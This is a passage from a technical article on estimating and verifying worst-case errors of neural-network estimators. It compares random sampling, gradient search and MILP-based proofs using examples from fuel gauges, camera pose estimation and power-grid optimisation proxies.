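| 3 | 1 | 1 (cut back from 1.3) | 5.0 |

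The fuel level stays at 20 because changing it moves the truth and the estimate by the same amount.

Gradient ascent's advantage over random sampling grows with the number of inputs. For the gauge that averages twelve noisy sensors, the maximum is at a corner of the input range, and a random draw comes within 10% of the maximum about once in 1.1 × 10¹¹ tries. Gradient ascent with steps of 0.25 reaches it in at most eight steps from almost any starting point, because every noise term moves the same way and none has to move more than 2.

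The result is still a lower bound. The search computes the error at a few dozen points, and when it stops, it has established at most that no small move from the last point raises the error. It also lacks the statistical guarantee of random sampling, because the formula for the fraction of larger errors requires independent draws. A tester can get that guarantee by running a separate random sample, as Roy and colleagues did for four of their optical networks. None of the 100,000 random settings produced an error as large as the one the search found, so with 97.5% confidence at most 0.0037% of settings do.

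### Local maxima and misleading slopes

Suppose the car parks only on roads where w lies between −0.5 and 1, and the tank holds 25 litres. The gauge can now read up to 5 litres too high but only 3 litres too low. A climb that starts where the reading is slightly too low lowers it further and stops at an error of 3 litres. Every small move from there reduces the error, so this point is a *local maximum*. A third of random starting points lead to it.

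The standard remedy is to restart the search from many points. Two thirds of the starts in this example lead to the true maximum, so the chance that ten random starts all end at 3 litres is 1 in 3¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. For a real network, nobody knows that fraction, so this chance can't be calculated.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, tested a search with many starts against an exact solver. Their network proposes how much each power station should generate, and the "error" is the extra cost of its proposal over the cheapest possible schedule. The search ran on 200 parallel threads, from sampled starting points and in separate subregions of the input set. For a grid with 300 nodes, they let total demand vary by a common factor and allowed each node a further 5% either way:

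| Range of the common factor | Largest extra cost, search ($) | Largest extra cost, solver ($) | Solver finished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 544,924 | 546,038 | yes |
| ±1% | 562,348 | 564,263 | yes |
| ±2% | 572,166 | 572,464 | yes |
| ±5% | 572,166 | 651,164 | yes |
| ±10% | 572,166 | 596,983 | no |
| ±20% | 572,166 | 582,808 | no |

On the three smallest sets, the search came within 0.4% of the exact maximum in at most 37 seconds. At ±5% it fell 12% short. It returned the same value for the four largest sets, which suggests that it kept ending at the same local maximum.

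The solver's figures for ±10% and ±20% are also too low. Each set contains the smaller ones, so both include the demand pattern that costs an extra $651,164, but the solver had found nothing as bad after six hours. An engineer who tests several nested sets should therefore include the worst point from each set when testing the next. On a larger grid, with 1,354 nodes, the solver finished none of the six cases, and the search beat the solver's best result by 6% to 62% in under 90 seconds.

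A search that follows slopes can also get stuck where it starts. If the car stands on level ground and there is no noise, the gauge is exactly right, and any change in w or ν would increase the error. But the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, where many software libraries return a slope of zero, so a search that starts there never moves. Roy and colleagues had a similar problem at the centre of their tolerance box, where the slope with respect to one kind of misalignment is zero, so they shifted the starting point by a small random amount.

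Gradient ascent is almost as bad as sampling at finding the estimator's narrow spike. Away from the spike, the slope only leads towards larger noise, so the search settles at an error of 0.1 instead of 5.1 unless it happens to start on the spike.

Sometimes the slope takes too much computation to find exactly. Chen and colleagues would have had to solve an optimisation problem at every step to find the cheapest schedule, so they approximated its cost from 50,000 solved cases. The approximation never exceeds the true minimum cost, so the search maximises an overestimate of the error. The tester then has to compute the exact error at the final point before reporting it as a lower bound.

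The search must also maximise the error that the engineer cares about. For networks that predict the flow in a heat exchanger, Roy and colleagues first searched for settings that maximised the error over the whole pressure and velocity field. In 6 of 30 networks, the resulting error in mean pressure was smaller than the largest error from random settings. When they instead searched for settings that maximised the error in mean pressure, they found a larger error than any of the 1,000 random settings produced, in every network.

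### Searching without gradients

Some simulators provide no gradients, and a tester may have only a compiled program to run. Several methods need nothing but the error at each point:

- Differential evolution keeps a population of points and makes new candidates by adding the difference between two of them to a third. A candidate survives if its error is larger than that of the point it would replace.
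- CMA-ES draws points from a bell-shaped cloud, then shifts and stretches the cloud towards the points with the largest errors.
- Coordinate ascent over corners starts with every input at one end of its range, flips one input at a time to the other end, and keeps each flip that raises the error.

Roy and colleagues ran all three alongside gradient ascent. For networks trained with random misalignments, a single climb of 30 gradient steps reached 97–100% of the largest error that any method found on three of the four tasks. CMA-ES had reached 73–90% after 1,200 evaluations on the four tasks and was still improving. But for networks trained without misalignments, coordinate ascent found the largest error in 13 of 20 cases. A tester can't know in advance which method will find the largest error, and each one can only raise s, so there is little reason to run just one. Computing the slopes once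 at the centre and extrapolating to the edges of the box is not a substitute, because the resulting estimates ranged from 0.27 to 1.79 times the error that the full search found.

Bemporad uses the DIRECT algorithm, which divides the input set into ever smaller boxes so that it can't get permanently stuck at a local maximum. Bemporad's training procedure returns the largest error this search finds as its "error bound", but that number is an upper bound only if the search has found the global maximum.

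One entrant in the 2026 verification contest, SobolBox, relied on search even for its positive verdicts. It evaluates evenly spread points, refines the most extreme outputs with optimisers, and reports that a property holds if the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation. This range can be narrower than the true range but never wider, so the verdicts are unsound, as noted in the tool's own description. According to Ladner and colleagues, a wrong verdict loses 150 points and a right one earns 10, so reporting that a property holds on this basis raises the expected score only if the verdict is right more than 15 times in 16.

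### Noise, attack and proof on one sensor

Eric Wong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Bosch compared random noise, directed search and proof on the same estimator in *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (2020). The estimator computes how much fuel an engine has just injected, using a time series from one sensor and a single reading from another. It has one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs because it must fit on an engine controller.

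The team trained it on 20,000 recorded examples and tested it on 1,000 others. Around each test example they allowed noise of up to 1% of full scale on every reading of the first sensor and 0.1% on the second, in line with the noise they had observed. They then measured the relative error, which is the error divided by the true quantity, in five ways:

- with no added noise
- with random noise, averaged over 1,000 draws per example
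- with the noise that ten steps of projected gradient ascent found
- with the worst possible noise, from an exact MILP
- with a relaxed bound, which is faster to compute but looser

The table gives the average over the test examples for four versions of the network:

| Relative error | Standard training | Training with random noise | Robust training | Robust for large quantities only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
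| No noise | 6.61% | 6.79% | 10.78% | 6.53% |
| Random noise | 8.76% | 7.86% | 10.89% | 8.21% |
| Directed search | 43.88% | 33.38% | 16.40% | 34.26% |
| Exact maximum | 45.63% | 35.07% | 16.51% | 35.55% |
| Relaxed bound | 50.09% | 40.29% | 16.84% | 38.78% |

For the standard network, the worst noise adds 39.02 percentage points to the error. Random noise adds 2.15 points, about 6% of that increase, and directed search adds 37.27 points, about 96%. The relaxed bound from the quick proof exceeds the exact maximum by 4.46 points, more than twice the 1.75 points by which directed search falls short of it.

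Ten steps were enough partly because the problem is easy. Each step moves a reading by a quarter of its noise limit, so the search can get from the centre of the box to any edge in four steps. The boxes are small, and a network with 32 ReLUs has few places inside each one where its slope changes. The exact calculation was also quick, taking 15 to 20 minutes for all 1,000 examples.

For larger regression networks, the true maximum often can't be computed, so it is harder to judge how close a search came to it. Roy and colleagues computed proven bounds for two networks. These bounds confirm that the search reached at least 92% of the true maximum, but only when every tolerance was cut to 0.5% of its full width or less.

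The random-noise row in the table makes sampling look weaker than it is because it averages the 1,000 draws for each example, while the sampled lower bound s takes the largest. The paper doesn't give the length of the time series, but if it had 50 readings with equal influence on the estimate, the largest of 1,000 draws would add about a quarter of the worst-case increase. That would put the standard network near 17% instead of 8.76%, still far below the 43.88% from directed search.

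Each proof also covers only a small box around one recorded example. The MILP finds the largest error in each box, and the 16.5% in the table is the average of 1,000 of these maxima. For the robust network, the maxima average 34.52% among examples in the lowest fifth of fuel quantities, so at least one test example can have a relative error that large. For the standard network, that average is 125.43%. Readings outside all 1,000 boxes have no guarantee, because the team had recorded data but no forward model.

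### Training against the worst case

The robust network comes from a change in the training target. Ordinary training minimises the squared difference between the estimate and the true quantity y. Wong and colleagues instead computed a proven lowest estimate p and highest estimate q over the noise box around each training example, and minimised

max((p − y)², (q − y)²)

This is an upper bound on the squared error under any allowed noise. Because p and q come from the relaxation, training lowers the network's real worst-case error and also favours weights for which the relaxation is tight. The gap between the relaxed bound and the error found by search fell from 6.21 points for the standard network to 0.44 for the robust one. Giraud and colleagues likewise put verified bounds into the training target of their power grid networks.

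The robust network is less accurate under ordinary conditions. Its error is 10.78% without noise, compared with 6.61% for the standard network, and 10.89% with random noise, compared with 8.76%. If sensor noise is random and independent, the standard network is better than the robust one, and the network trained with random noise is better still. The robust network is worth using only if the readings can drift or fail together, or if someone requires a guarantee. Wong and colleagues concede that a fuel sensor may never encounter worst-case noise in practice, and they present the bound as a specification that an engineer can design around.

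They also found a compromise that sacrifices less accuracy, for engines in which large injections matter most. It gives the ordinary target a weight of 0.8 over all examples and the robust target a weight of 0.2 over quantities above 0.6 of full scale. In that upper range, the guaranteed average is 10.69%, against 17.78% for the standard network, while the error without noise rises only from 2.7% to about 3%. Small quantities remain unprotected, with an average maximum of 107.48% in the lowest fifth.

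A developer can also train on the bad inputs that a search finds. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes the usual loop, in which gradient ascent looks for the worst input near each training example and gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce the error there. This is possible even where proven bounds are useless, but it reduces only a lower bound on the worst-case error, so the finished network has no guarantee. The network may also learn to resist one particular search, for instance by flattening the gradients that the search follows, without becoming more accurate.

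To test for this, Roy and colleagues continued training their networks for 30 passes through the data, using settings from a two-step gradient search in about half of the batches and random settings in the rest. Compared with the same extra training on random settings alone, this lowered the searched error by 13% to 44% on average, depending on the task. These networks also had the lowest errors of all six training methods under CMA-ES and the two corner searches, none of which the training had used. On all four tasks, their average error on correctly set hardware was slightly lower than after the extra training on random settings alone.

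## Proofs that include the sensors: camera position, robot location and aircraft fuel

With a forward model, which the engine-sensor team lacked, a proof can cover every state in the uncertainty set instead of small boxes around recorded readings. But verification is harder, because the network takes readings as input while the verifier starts with ranges for the state and the noise. The readings that these ranges can produce usually form a curved region with no simple description. The verifier also has to track which state produced each reading, because the right answer is part of the state. Bounding the right answer and the estimate separately gives only a very loose bound on the error, such as the 50 litres for the car's fuel gauge.

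### Errors on a grid

Zakrzewski developed a grid method for networks on commercial aircraft in *Verification of performance of a neural network estimator* (2002), before turning to random sampling. The method checks the network against a look-up table. It evaluates the error at every node of a uniform grid and derives an upper bound that also holds between the nodes. According to Sidrane and colleagues, the slopes of the network and the table are easy to bound because the network has a single hidden layer and the table replaces the forward model. The error bound therefore applies to the table, which may differ from the real sensor equations.

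The other difficulty is the number of grid points. Zakrzewski's 2004 patent application estimates that checking a grid with 20 intervals per variable would take just under ten days for ten variables and more than 400 billion years for twenty.

### Tiles instead of points

Yang and Rinard replaced the grid points with tiles, small regions that together cover all the states. Their network locates a camera above a straight road with a centre line and two side lines. The state consists of the camera's sideways offset, from −40 to 40 length units, and its angle, from −60° to 60°. One unit is roughly 5 cm, so the offset range is about 4 metres. The network estimates both variables from a greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels.

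The method has five steps:

1. Divide the states into tiles. The main experiment used tiles 0.1 units wide and 0.1° high.
2. For each tile i, find the range of the true value, from l_i to u_i. For the offset, these are simply the tile's edges.
3. Find the range of every pixel. As the camera moves within the tile, each pixel's line of sight sweeps over a patch of road, and the darkest and brightest points of the patch are the ends of the pixel's range. Together these ranges form a box that contains every image the tile can produce.
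4. Find the network's lowest and highest outputs on that box, l'_i and u'_i, using the exact ReLU encoding and a MILP solver.
5. Compute the tile's error bound:

e_i = max(u'_i − l_i, u_i − l'_i)

Suppose the true offset in a tile lies between 10.0 and 10.1, and the network's output lies between 9.7 and 10.6. The estimate can be at most 10.6 − 10.0 = 0.6 too high and at most 10.1 − 9.7 = 0.4 too low, so e_i is the larger of the two, 0.6. The largest e_i over all the tiles is a verified upper bound on the estimation error for the whole uncertainty set.

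To see how tight the bounds were, Yang and Rinard also computed the network's actual errors at points inside each tile:

| Quantity | Verified upper bound | Largest sampled error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 12.66 units (about 63 cm) | 9.12 units (about 46 cm) | 3.54 units |
| Angle | 7.13° | 4.08° | 3.05° |

Each of the 960,000 tiles required solving four optimisation problems to find the lowest and highest values for each of the two outputs. The run took about 15 hours on 40 processors, or roughly half a second of processor time per problem.

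The gaps are much smaller in 99% of the state space, where the bound exceeds the sampled error by less than 1.41 units for the offset and 1.9° for the angle. In most regions where the bound is large, the network does make large errors.

### Where the tiles lose accuracy

Yang and Rinard identify two sources of looseness. The first is that step 5 compares the range of true values with the range of outputs without accounting for which values occur together, so even a perfect network would get a bound of 0.1, the width of a tile.

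The first source can't explain much of the gap. If the box contained only real images, the highest output u'_i would come from some state in the tile. That state's true value is at most u_i, so the network's error there would be at least u'_i − u_i. The formula gives u'_i − l_i, which is larger by exactly the width of the tile. The same reasoning applies to the lowest output. This source therefore adds at most 0.1 units to a gap of 3.54, and at most 0.1° to a gap of 3.05°.

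The second source is the images in the box that no camera could take. When the camera moves sideways, a painted line may leave one pixel as it enters the next. The box lets each pixel vary independently over its full range, so it includes images where both pixels are bright or both are dark. The network may make much larger errors on such images than on real ones.

Smaller tiles reduce both kinds of looseness. For the car's gauge, dividing the fuel level into 1-litre tiles would lower the bound from 50 litres to 6, and 0.1-litre tiles would lower it to 5.1. Yang and Rinard tried tile widths from 0.05 to 0.8, and each reduction tightened the bounds. The total time was shortest at a width of about 0.2. Narrower tiles took longer because halving the width quadruples the number of tiles. Wider tiles also took longer, even though there were fewer of them, because more ReLUs can be either on or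 off within each tile, which makes each problem much harder.

### Two variables or 1,024 pixels

The camera's offset and angle determine all 1,024 pixels of the image, so the tester has to search only two dimensions rather than 1,024. Yang and Rinard placed their samples on a regular grid with a spacing of 0.05, which takes about 3.8 million images to cover the full range of states. Every camera position is then within 0.025 units and 0.025° of a tested one. A larger error could still occur between the points, as with the narrow spike, but it would have to rise and fall within a few millimetres of camera movement.

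The number of pixels does affect the proof. The upper half of the image always shows sky, so only 512 pixels can change. The real images form a two-dimensional surface, but step 3 encloses each piece of it in a box with up to 512 dimensions. The sampling was also thorough enough to leave little room for a missed maximum, so most of the gap in this study probably comes from the proof.

### Putting the sensor equations into the optimisation problem

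Sidrane and colleagues link each state to its sensor reading by encoding the forward model and the network in a single MILP. A MILP allows only linear constraints and variables restricted to whole numbers where needed, so it can't contain a square root or a sine directly. They therefore enclose each curved function between two chains of straight line segments.

For x between 1 and 15, a straight line joining the ends of the curve x² lies above it, by as much as 49 at the middle. Four shorter lines, each spanning a quarter of the interval, are never more than 3.1 above the curve. Tangents bound the curve from below in the same way. Sidrane and colleagues use four pieces above and five below for this function, which keeps the error of both bounds within 2% of the function's range.

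A longer formula needs one enclosure for each step. A robot's distance from a beacon, for instance, is

√((x − x₁)² + (y − y₁)²)

where (x, y) is the robot's position and (x₁, y₁) the beacon's. The program introduces a variable for each square, adds the two squares, and introduces another variable for the root. The pieces of each chain are linear, and switches select the piece that applies, much as a switch turns a ReLU on or off.

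The solver then maximises |z − NN(y)|, where y now stands for all the readings, subject to three conditions:

- the state and the noise lie in the uncertainty set
- the readings y lie between the piecewise linear bounds on f(x, ν)
- NN(y) is the network's exact output for those readings

Every real combination of state, noise and reading satisfies these conditions, so the maximum is at least e*. Some impossible combinations also satisfy them, which may make the maximum larger than e*.

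Unlike the tile method, this program constrains the true quantity z and the reading together, so raising one affects the other. The car's gauge has a linear forward model, so it needs no enclosure. A single program over its whole uncertainty set gives exactly 5 litres.

The first test was of a network that estimates a robot's position in a room from its distances to two beacons at the corners of the back wall. Sidrane and colleagues proved that, with noise of up to three standard deviations, the error could not exceed 3.95 feet in one coordinate and 3.96 feet in the other. They solved one optimisation problem for each coordinate. This is the task in which the largest errors found by random sampling came close to the proven bounds.

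### The aircraft fuel gauge

The fuel gauge's four state variables are the fuel mass, the aircraft's roll and pitch, and the outside air pressure. Nine pressure sensors in the tank and a three-axis acceleration measurement supply twelve readings, each with its own noise. The network has three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 12 ReLUs and estimates the fuel in about 6 microseconds. A conventional statistical calculation using the same readings took 26 seconds on average and sometimes failed to converge to an accurate answer.

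Each pressure sensor obeys the equation

p = max(h_fuel − h_sensor, 0) · ρa/c + P_air + ν

Here h_fuel is the height of the fuel surface at the sensor and h_sensor is the height of the sensor. The factor ρa/c converts depth to pressure, where ρ is the fuel's density, a is the acceleration and c is a scaling constant. A sensor above the surface registers only air pressure and noise. The maximum with zero has the same form as a ReLU, so the MILP can represent it exactly. The sensor's height depends on the sines and cosines of roll and pitch, and these functions need enclosures.

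No formula gives the height of the fuel in a wing tank, because the tank has an irregular shape. Sidrane and colleagues instead used tables, calculated from a computer model of the tank, that list the height for each volume, roll and pitch. The tables split the problem into 7,488 cells. Building a separate MILP for each cell would have taken days, because the enclosures and the encoding take several minutes each time. The team therefore built one MILP for all the cells, copied it, and narrowed the ranges in each copy.

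Solving all the cells with noise of up to three standard deviations on every reading took 1.52 hours on 148 processor cores, or 0.73 seconds per cell. Without noise, it took 0.72 hours, so the twelve noise terms roughly doubled the time. On a grid with 20 intervals per variable, they would have multiplied the number of points by 7 × 10¹⁵.

Sampling also made the proof faster. In each cell, Sidrane and colleagues first drew random points and recorded the largest error, s_max. They then added the constraint

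|m − NN(y)| > s_max

where m is the true fuel mass. The solver can immediately discard any part of the problem whose upper bound is below s_max. The constraint doesn't affect soundness, because it removes only points whose errors are no larger than one already found. It reduced the solving time by up to 16%.

### Replaying the solver's worst case

The fuel gauge's verified bound was much higher than the largest sampled errors. The replay test showed that most of this gap arose because the samples had missed larger errors, so the enclosures had added little to the bound. While constructing the proof, the solver had in effect also run a directed search for large errors, and replaying its result took one run of the model per cell.

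If the replayed error had been far below the bound, it would have shown that the solver's worst point was partly an artefact of the enclosures, but the true maximum error could still have been close to the bound at another point. An engineer could then refine the enclosures around the solver's point and solve again, or start a gradient search from it.

The replay test also requires the state to be in the program. Yang and Rinard's solver returns the worst image in a box, but that image may not correspond to any camera position, in which case the engineer has no state to feed back into the forward model.

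### When two states give the same reading

A large verified bound may be due to the sensors and not the network, as with the car's gauge, where 20 litres and 30 litres can give the same reading. In general, if two states with true values z₁ and z₂ can produce the same reading, any estimator's error in at least one of them is at least

|z₁ − z₂| / 2

The largest such value over all pairs of states is a lower bound on the worst-case error of any estimator that uses these sensors. An ideal estimator of a single quantity achieves this bound by always returning the midpoint of the lowest and highest values that fit the reading.

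Suppose, in an invented example, that the robot's beacons stand at the two ends of a 30-foot wall. A robot touching the wall at its midpoint is 15 feet from each beacon. A robot 3 feet straight out from the midpoint is √(15² + 3²) ≈ 15.3 feet from each. If noise can shift each distance reading by 0.15 feet, both robots can get two readings of about 15.15 feet. Any estimator, however long it is trained, will be wrong by at least 1.5 feet for one of them.

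A third beacon on the opposite wall would help tell the two robots apart. If the room is 20 feet deep and the beacon is in a far corner, the robots are 25.0 and 22.7 feet from it. That 2.3-foot difference is too large to come from noise of 0.15 feet.

Sidrane and colleagues found that the verified error in their own room varied with the robot's position, which they attribute to beacon placement. They suggest adding beacons or collecting more training data from the difficult regions. Adding a beacon can reduce the lowest achievable error, whereas more data can only bring the network's error closer to that limit.

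An engineer can use the same enclosures to estimate the floor before training any network. The program contains two copies of the forward model, requires their readings to be equal, and maximises z₁ − z₂. Half of that maximum is only an upper bound on the floor, because the enclosures may allow impossible readings. Any actual pair of states with the same reading gives a lower bound on the floor, and therefore on e*. If this lower bound exceeds the tolerance, the sensors have to change.

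For the aircraft fuel gauge, the network seems more likely to be the source of the error. Sidrane and colleagues computed bounds for four noise levels, including zero, and at every level most cells had a maximum error of 5–10%. Sensor noise can't explain the errors that remain without it. Two different states could still produce identical noise-free readings, but that is unlikely with twelve readings for four state variables. The team also suggests retraining the network.

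### Cameras that can move in any direction

A digital image has a finite number of pixels, so a small enough camera movement usually leaves it unchanged. Some ambiguity about the camera's position and orientation is therefore unavoidable. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) includes this effect in an error bound. Its network estimates a camera's pose, the six variables that describe position and orientation, from a black-and-white image of a known traffic sign.

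The method returns to the grid. It computes the image and the network's error at regularly spaced poses, then allows for the poses in between:

error ≤ (δ + η)(L_cam · L_NN + 1) + ε

Here ε is the largest error on the grid and η is the grid spacing. L_cam limits how fast the image changes with the pose, and L_NN limits how fast the estimate changes with the image. The last term, δ, is the largest distance between two poses that give the same image.

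The grid for the sign had 1.58 million poses, spaced 50 mm and 5° apart. The largest position error on the grid was 375.4 mm, and the formula gave a bound of 433.7 mm for all poses. The gap is much narrower than one would expect with six variables and such a coarse grid.

However, the bound relies on doubtful constants. Santa Cruz and colleagues set δ to zero because no two poses on the grid gave identical images. That check doesn't cover the poses between grid points, and they note that poses less than a pixel apart can give the same image.

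The value L_cam = 1 is a more serious problem. A black-and-white image changes by whole pixels, and an arbitrarily small camera movement can cause such a change, so no finite L_cam is valid for every movement. A positive δ might allow for these jumps, but the calculation uses zero.

L_NN also looks too small. The calculation uses about 0.165, and the images have at most 640 × 480 pixels, so changing every pixel could move the estimated position by at most 0.165 × √307,200, or about 92 mm. The camera's distance from the sign varies by about a metre, so a network this insensitive would have to make an error of more than 400 mm somewhere, which is larger than any error on the grid. The constant may refer to rescaled outputs, in which case the formula should use a larger value. 375.4 mm is still a valid lower bound on the worst-case error for ideal images, but this argument doesn't prove that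 433.7 mm is an upper bound.

*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) avoids these constants by returning a set of poses instead of one estimate. Before any image arrives, the program divides the pose space into thousands of boxes and computes, for each box, a set that contains every image its poses can produce. When an image arrives, the program discards every box that could not have produced it and trims the others. It never removes a pose that could have produced the image, so the true pose is always in the returned set.

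In tests on 100 simulated views of a runway from a landing aircraft, the set always contained the true pose. With the painted runway number as the target, the set filled an average of 0.16% of the pose space. A box of that volume with the same proportions as the pose space would still span about 34% of each of the six ranges, since 0.34⁶ is about 0.0016. The sets were this large partly because the enclosures were loose and partly because the images were really ambiguous. They were larger for distant views, because runways look much alike from far away.

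On 138 images from a real camera, the set again contained the true pose every time. It filled 5.54% of the pose space on average, or 1.17% after basic noise removal. Such a set could also be used to check a neural network's estimates while it is in use, because the error of each estimate can be no larger than the distance from it to the farthest pose in the set. The current program takes two to three seconds per image.

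Both of these methods require a flat target with a known outline. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) handles much richer scenes, built from up to 750,000 coloured, partly transparent blobs that software can fit to photographs. For a continuous range of camera poses, it computes a lower and an upper bound on the colour of every pixel, using CROWN's linear bounds for most steps.

Occlusion is one of the difficult steps because the blobs' front-to-back order may change as the camera moves. If the bound combined every possible order, several differently coloured blobs could all count as in front, and the pixel's upper bound could become white. Li and colleagues instead represent whether one blob hides the other in each pair. Their bounds could serve as the third step of the tile method for realistic scenes, but a verifier that kept only each pixel's range would again allow images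 that no camera could take.

### Estimators with a memory

All the estimators so far use one set of readings at a time. An observer, by contrast, updates its estimate continuously from a stream of readings. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* covers a type that tracks the system in internal coordinates, with one network to translate states into those coordinates and another to translate them back. The paper splits the error at time t into two parts:

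error(t) ≤ L · d(t) + E

Here d(t) is the distance between the observer's internal coordinates and the ones the first network assigns to the true state. L limits how fast the second network's output can change. E is the worst-case error, over a chosen set of states, from translating a state into the internal coordinates and back.

The term E depends only on the two networks, so a verifier can bound it without a model of the sensors. Some earlier error bounds for such observers depended on the exact translation, which is generally unknown, so nobody could compute them directly.

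## Measured gaps in power grid networks

Grid operators decide many times a day how much power each station should generate. They do this by solving *optimal power flow*, the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that meet the demand at every load (a point where customers draw power) without overloading any generator or transmission line. A neural network can approximate the solver's output in a fraction of the time. It takes the demand at each load as input and returns a setting for each generator.

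For one generator, write p for the optimal setting, p̂ for the network's prediction, and p_min and p_max for the limits. Two errors matter:

- distance from the optimum: |p̂ − p|
- limit violation: max(p̂ − p_max, p_min − p̂, 0)

The distance is an ordinary estimation error, except that the true value comes from an optimisation problem. The violation measures how far the prediction lies outside the permitted range. The optimum is always within that range, so the violation can't exceed the distance. For example, a prediction 100 MW outside the range is wrong by at least 100 MW. The loads are the only uncertain inputs, and the network receives their exact values, so there is no sensor noise.

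### 100,000 samples against an exact solver

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, trained neural networks for seven test grids, using a linear approximation of the grid equations. Every network had three hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum.

The team drew 100,000 load patterns, trained on 80,000 of them, and took the largest violation over all 100,000 as the sampled lower bound. They then maximised the violation over the whole box of loads with a MILP, which they solved to optimality. The figures for generator limits are averages over five networks per grid:

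| Loads | Generators | Largest violation in the samples (MW) | MILP maximum (MW) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 21 | 2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 21 | 10 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 5.2 |
| 42 | 4 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 5.6 |
| 99 | 19 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 6.7 |
| 113 | 12 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 6.9 |
| 199 | 57 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 7.7 |

On the grid with 99 loads, the average violation on the test patterns was 8.2 MW. The MILP maximum is about 120 times that, and nearly a quarter of the grid's maximum demand. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) cites three studies in which the worst case was often orders of magnitude worse than the average. It attributes the slow adoption of such networks to the lack of worst-case guarantees.

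To maximise the distance from the optimum, the MILP must also represent the optimum, so Venzke and colleagues added the conditions that define a cheapest solution. One of these is that every limit is either exactly reached or has no effect on the cost, and the program uses a binary variable to represent each of these alternatives. The extra variables make the problem harder. The solver finished for the five smaller grids, but not within three hours for the two largest.

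For those five grids, the ratios for distance were 1.2, 3.2, 10.4, 37.9 and 7.6. The grid with 42 loads had the ratio of 37.9. Its predictions on the samples missed the optimum by at most 0.5% of a generator's range, while the MILP found a miss of 18.6%. The grid with 99 loads had a ratio of 7.6, but its worst prediction was off by 266% of the generator's range.

### Does the number of loads explain the ratio?

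The ratio for generator limits rises with the number of loads, as expected from concentration of measure. If the 99 loads were equal in size, total demand in 100,000 random patterns would stay between about 75% and 85% of its maximum, although the box allows anything from 60% to 100%. Venzke and colleagues used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the values of each load evenly over its range but doesn't make many loads reach their extremes together.

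The arrangement of the outputs may add to the effect. The network predicts the output of every generator except one, the slack generator, which meets the remaining demand. Its error is therefore minus the sum of all the other errors. These errors partly cancel in a random pattern, but they can add up in the worst one. The slack generator had the worst violation in 18 of the 35 networks.

Still, the table isn't a controlled test of dimension. Two grids with 21 loads each have ratios of 2.1 and 5.2. Generators, lines and limits all differ from grid to grid, and the larger grids were harder for a network of fixed size to learn, with the mean prediction error rising from 0.04% with 3 loads to 0.90% with 199. The ratios for line limits follow no clear trend. In order of grid size, they are 1.1, 4.9, 3.2, 32.7, 5.4 and 5.0. This list omits the grid with 42 loads, where neither method found a violation.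 A controlled test would use the same grid and network throughout, varying 5, 20 and then all 99 loads while holding the rest fixed.

A later comparison also fails to show a steady rise. Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, studied networks that choose which power lines to switch off when wildfires threaten. They used a directed search to find the conditions under which these choices leave the most demand unserved, and compared the result with the largest of 100 random samples. The search found a larger shortfall for all twelve networks:

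| Junctions in the grid | Shortfall from search ÷ largest sampled shortfall |
|---|---|
| 14 | 1.1–1.6 |
| 24 | 2.6–3.6 |
| 118 | 1.2–1.4 |

The ratio was largest for the middle grid, but Chevalier and colleagues discarded random samples for which the solver failed. On the largest grid, the solver tended to fail when the network switched off many lines, so the discarded samples may have been some of the worst. Both numbers are lower bounds, and the researchers leave the upper bound to future work.

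### ReLUs that never switched in the samples

To save time, Venzke and colleagues fixed the on/off switch of every ReLU that was always on, or always off, across the training and test patterns. This step affects what their MILP results prove. On average, they fixed 56.5% of the ReLUs, or about 85 of the 150 in each network.

They took the idea from Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, but the original rule is stricter. It removes the switch only if lower and upper bounds on the ReLU's input prove that the input can't change sign anywhere in the region. Constant behaviour on 100,000 samples doesn't prove this, because the input could still change sign at a point that wasn't sampled.

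Suppose a ReLU turns on only when total demand exceeds 95% of its maximum. With 99 loads of equal size, it would be off in all 100,000 random patterns. If the MILP fixes the ReLU as off and keeps the other constraints, the ReLU's input must be zero or negative, which excludes every pattern with total demand above 95% of the maximum. The MILP still represents the network exactly on the remaining patterns, so its maximum is an error the network actually makes, but an excluded pattern could produce a larger one.

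The team also computed rigorous ranges for the ReLU inputs, and a ReLU can safely be fixed as active or inactive if its range excludes zero. But the rule they describe for fixing ReLUs uses only the samples. If any ReLU was fixed without proof, the MILP figures are attained errors, not sound upper bounds. The comparison with sampling still holds in that case, because the true maximum error is at least as large as the attained error, so the ratios in the table are minimum ratios.

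The result for line limits on the grid with 42 loads is more vulnerable. The MILP found a maximum violation of zero, which the paper presents as a certificate that no load pattern in the box can overload a line. If the MILP excluded some patterns without proof, one of them could still cause an overload.

### Training on a wider range than the certified one

Venzke and colleagues found that the worst load patterns lay on the boundary of the box. They certified the networks for three of the grids on smaller boxes, without retraining them. When each load could vary only between 68% and 92% of its maximum, instead of 60% and 100%, every worst-case figure fell below 20% of its original value. They therefore recommend training a network on a wider range of loads than the one it has to be certified for.

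Shrinking the box can never raise the maximum, so only the size of the drop is informative. The drop is large, but the experiment didn't include a network trained only on the smaller box for comparison. An operator who needs a guarantee up to 100% of maximum demand also can't simply extend the training range upwards, because above that level the optimisation problem often has no solution, and so there are no correct answers to train on.

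With 99 loads, most random patterns are near the boundary, because about 86% of them have at least one load near a limit, meaning within 1% of that load's range. But sampling almost never produces a pattern with most of the loads near their limits at once. The smaller box contains only 0.6⁹⁹, or about 10⁻²², of the volume of the larger one, so almost certainly none of the training patterns fell inside it. The network was still more accurate there, presumably because the smaller box lies in the middle of the training patterns.

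### When the proof is the loose part

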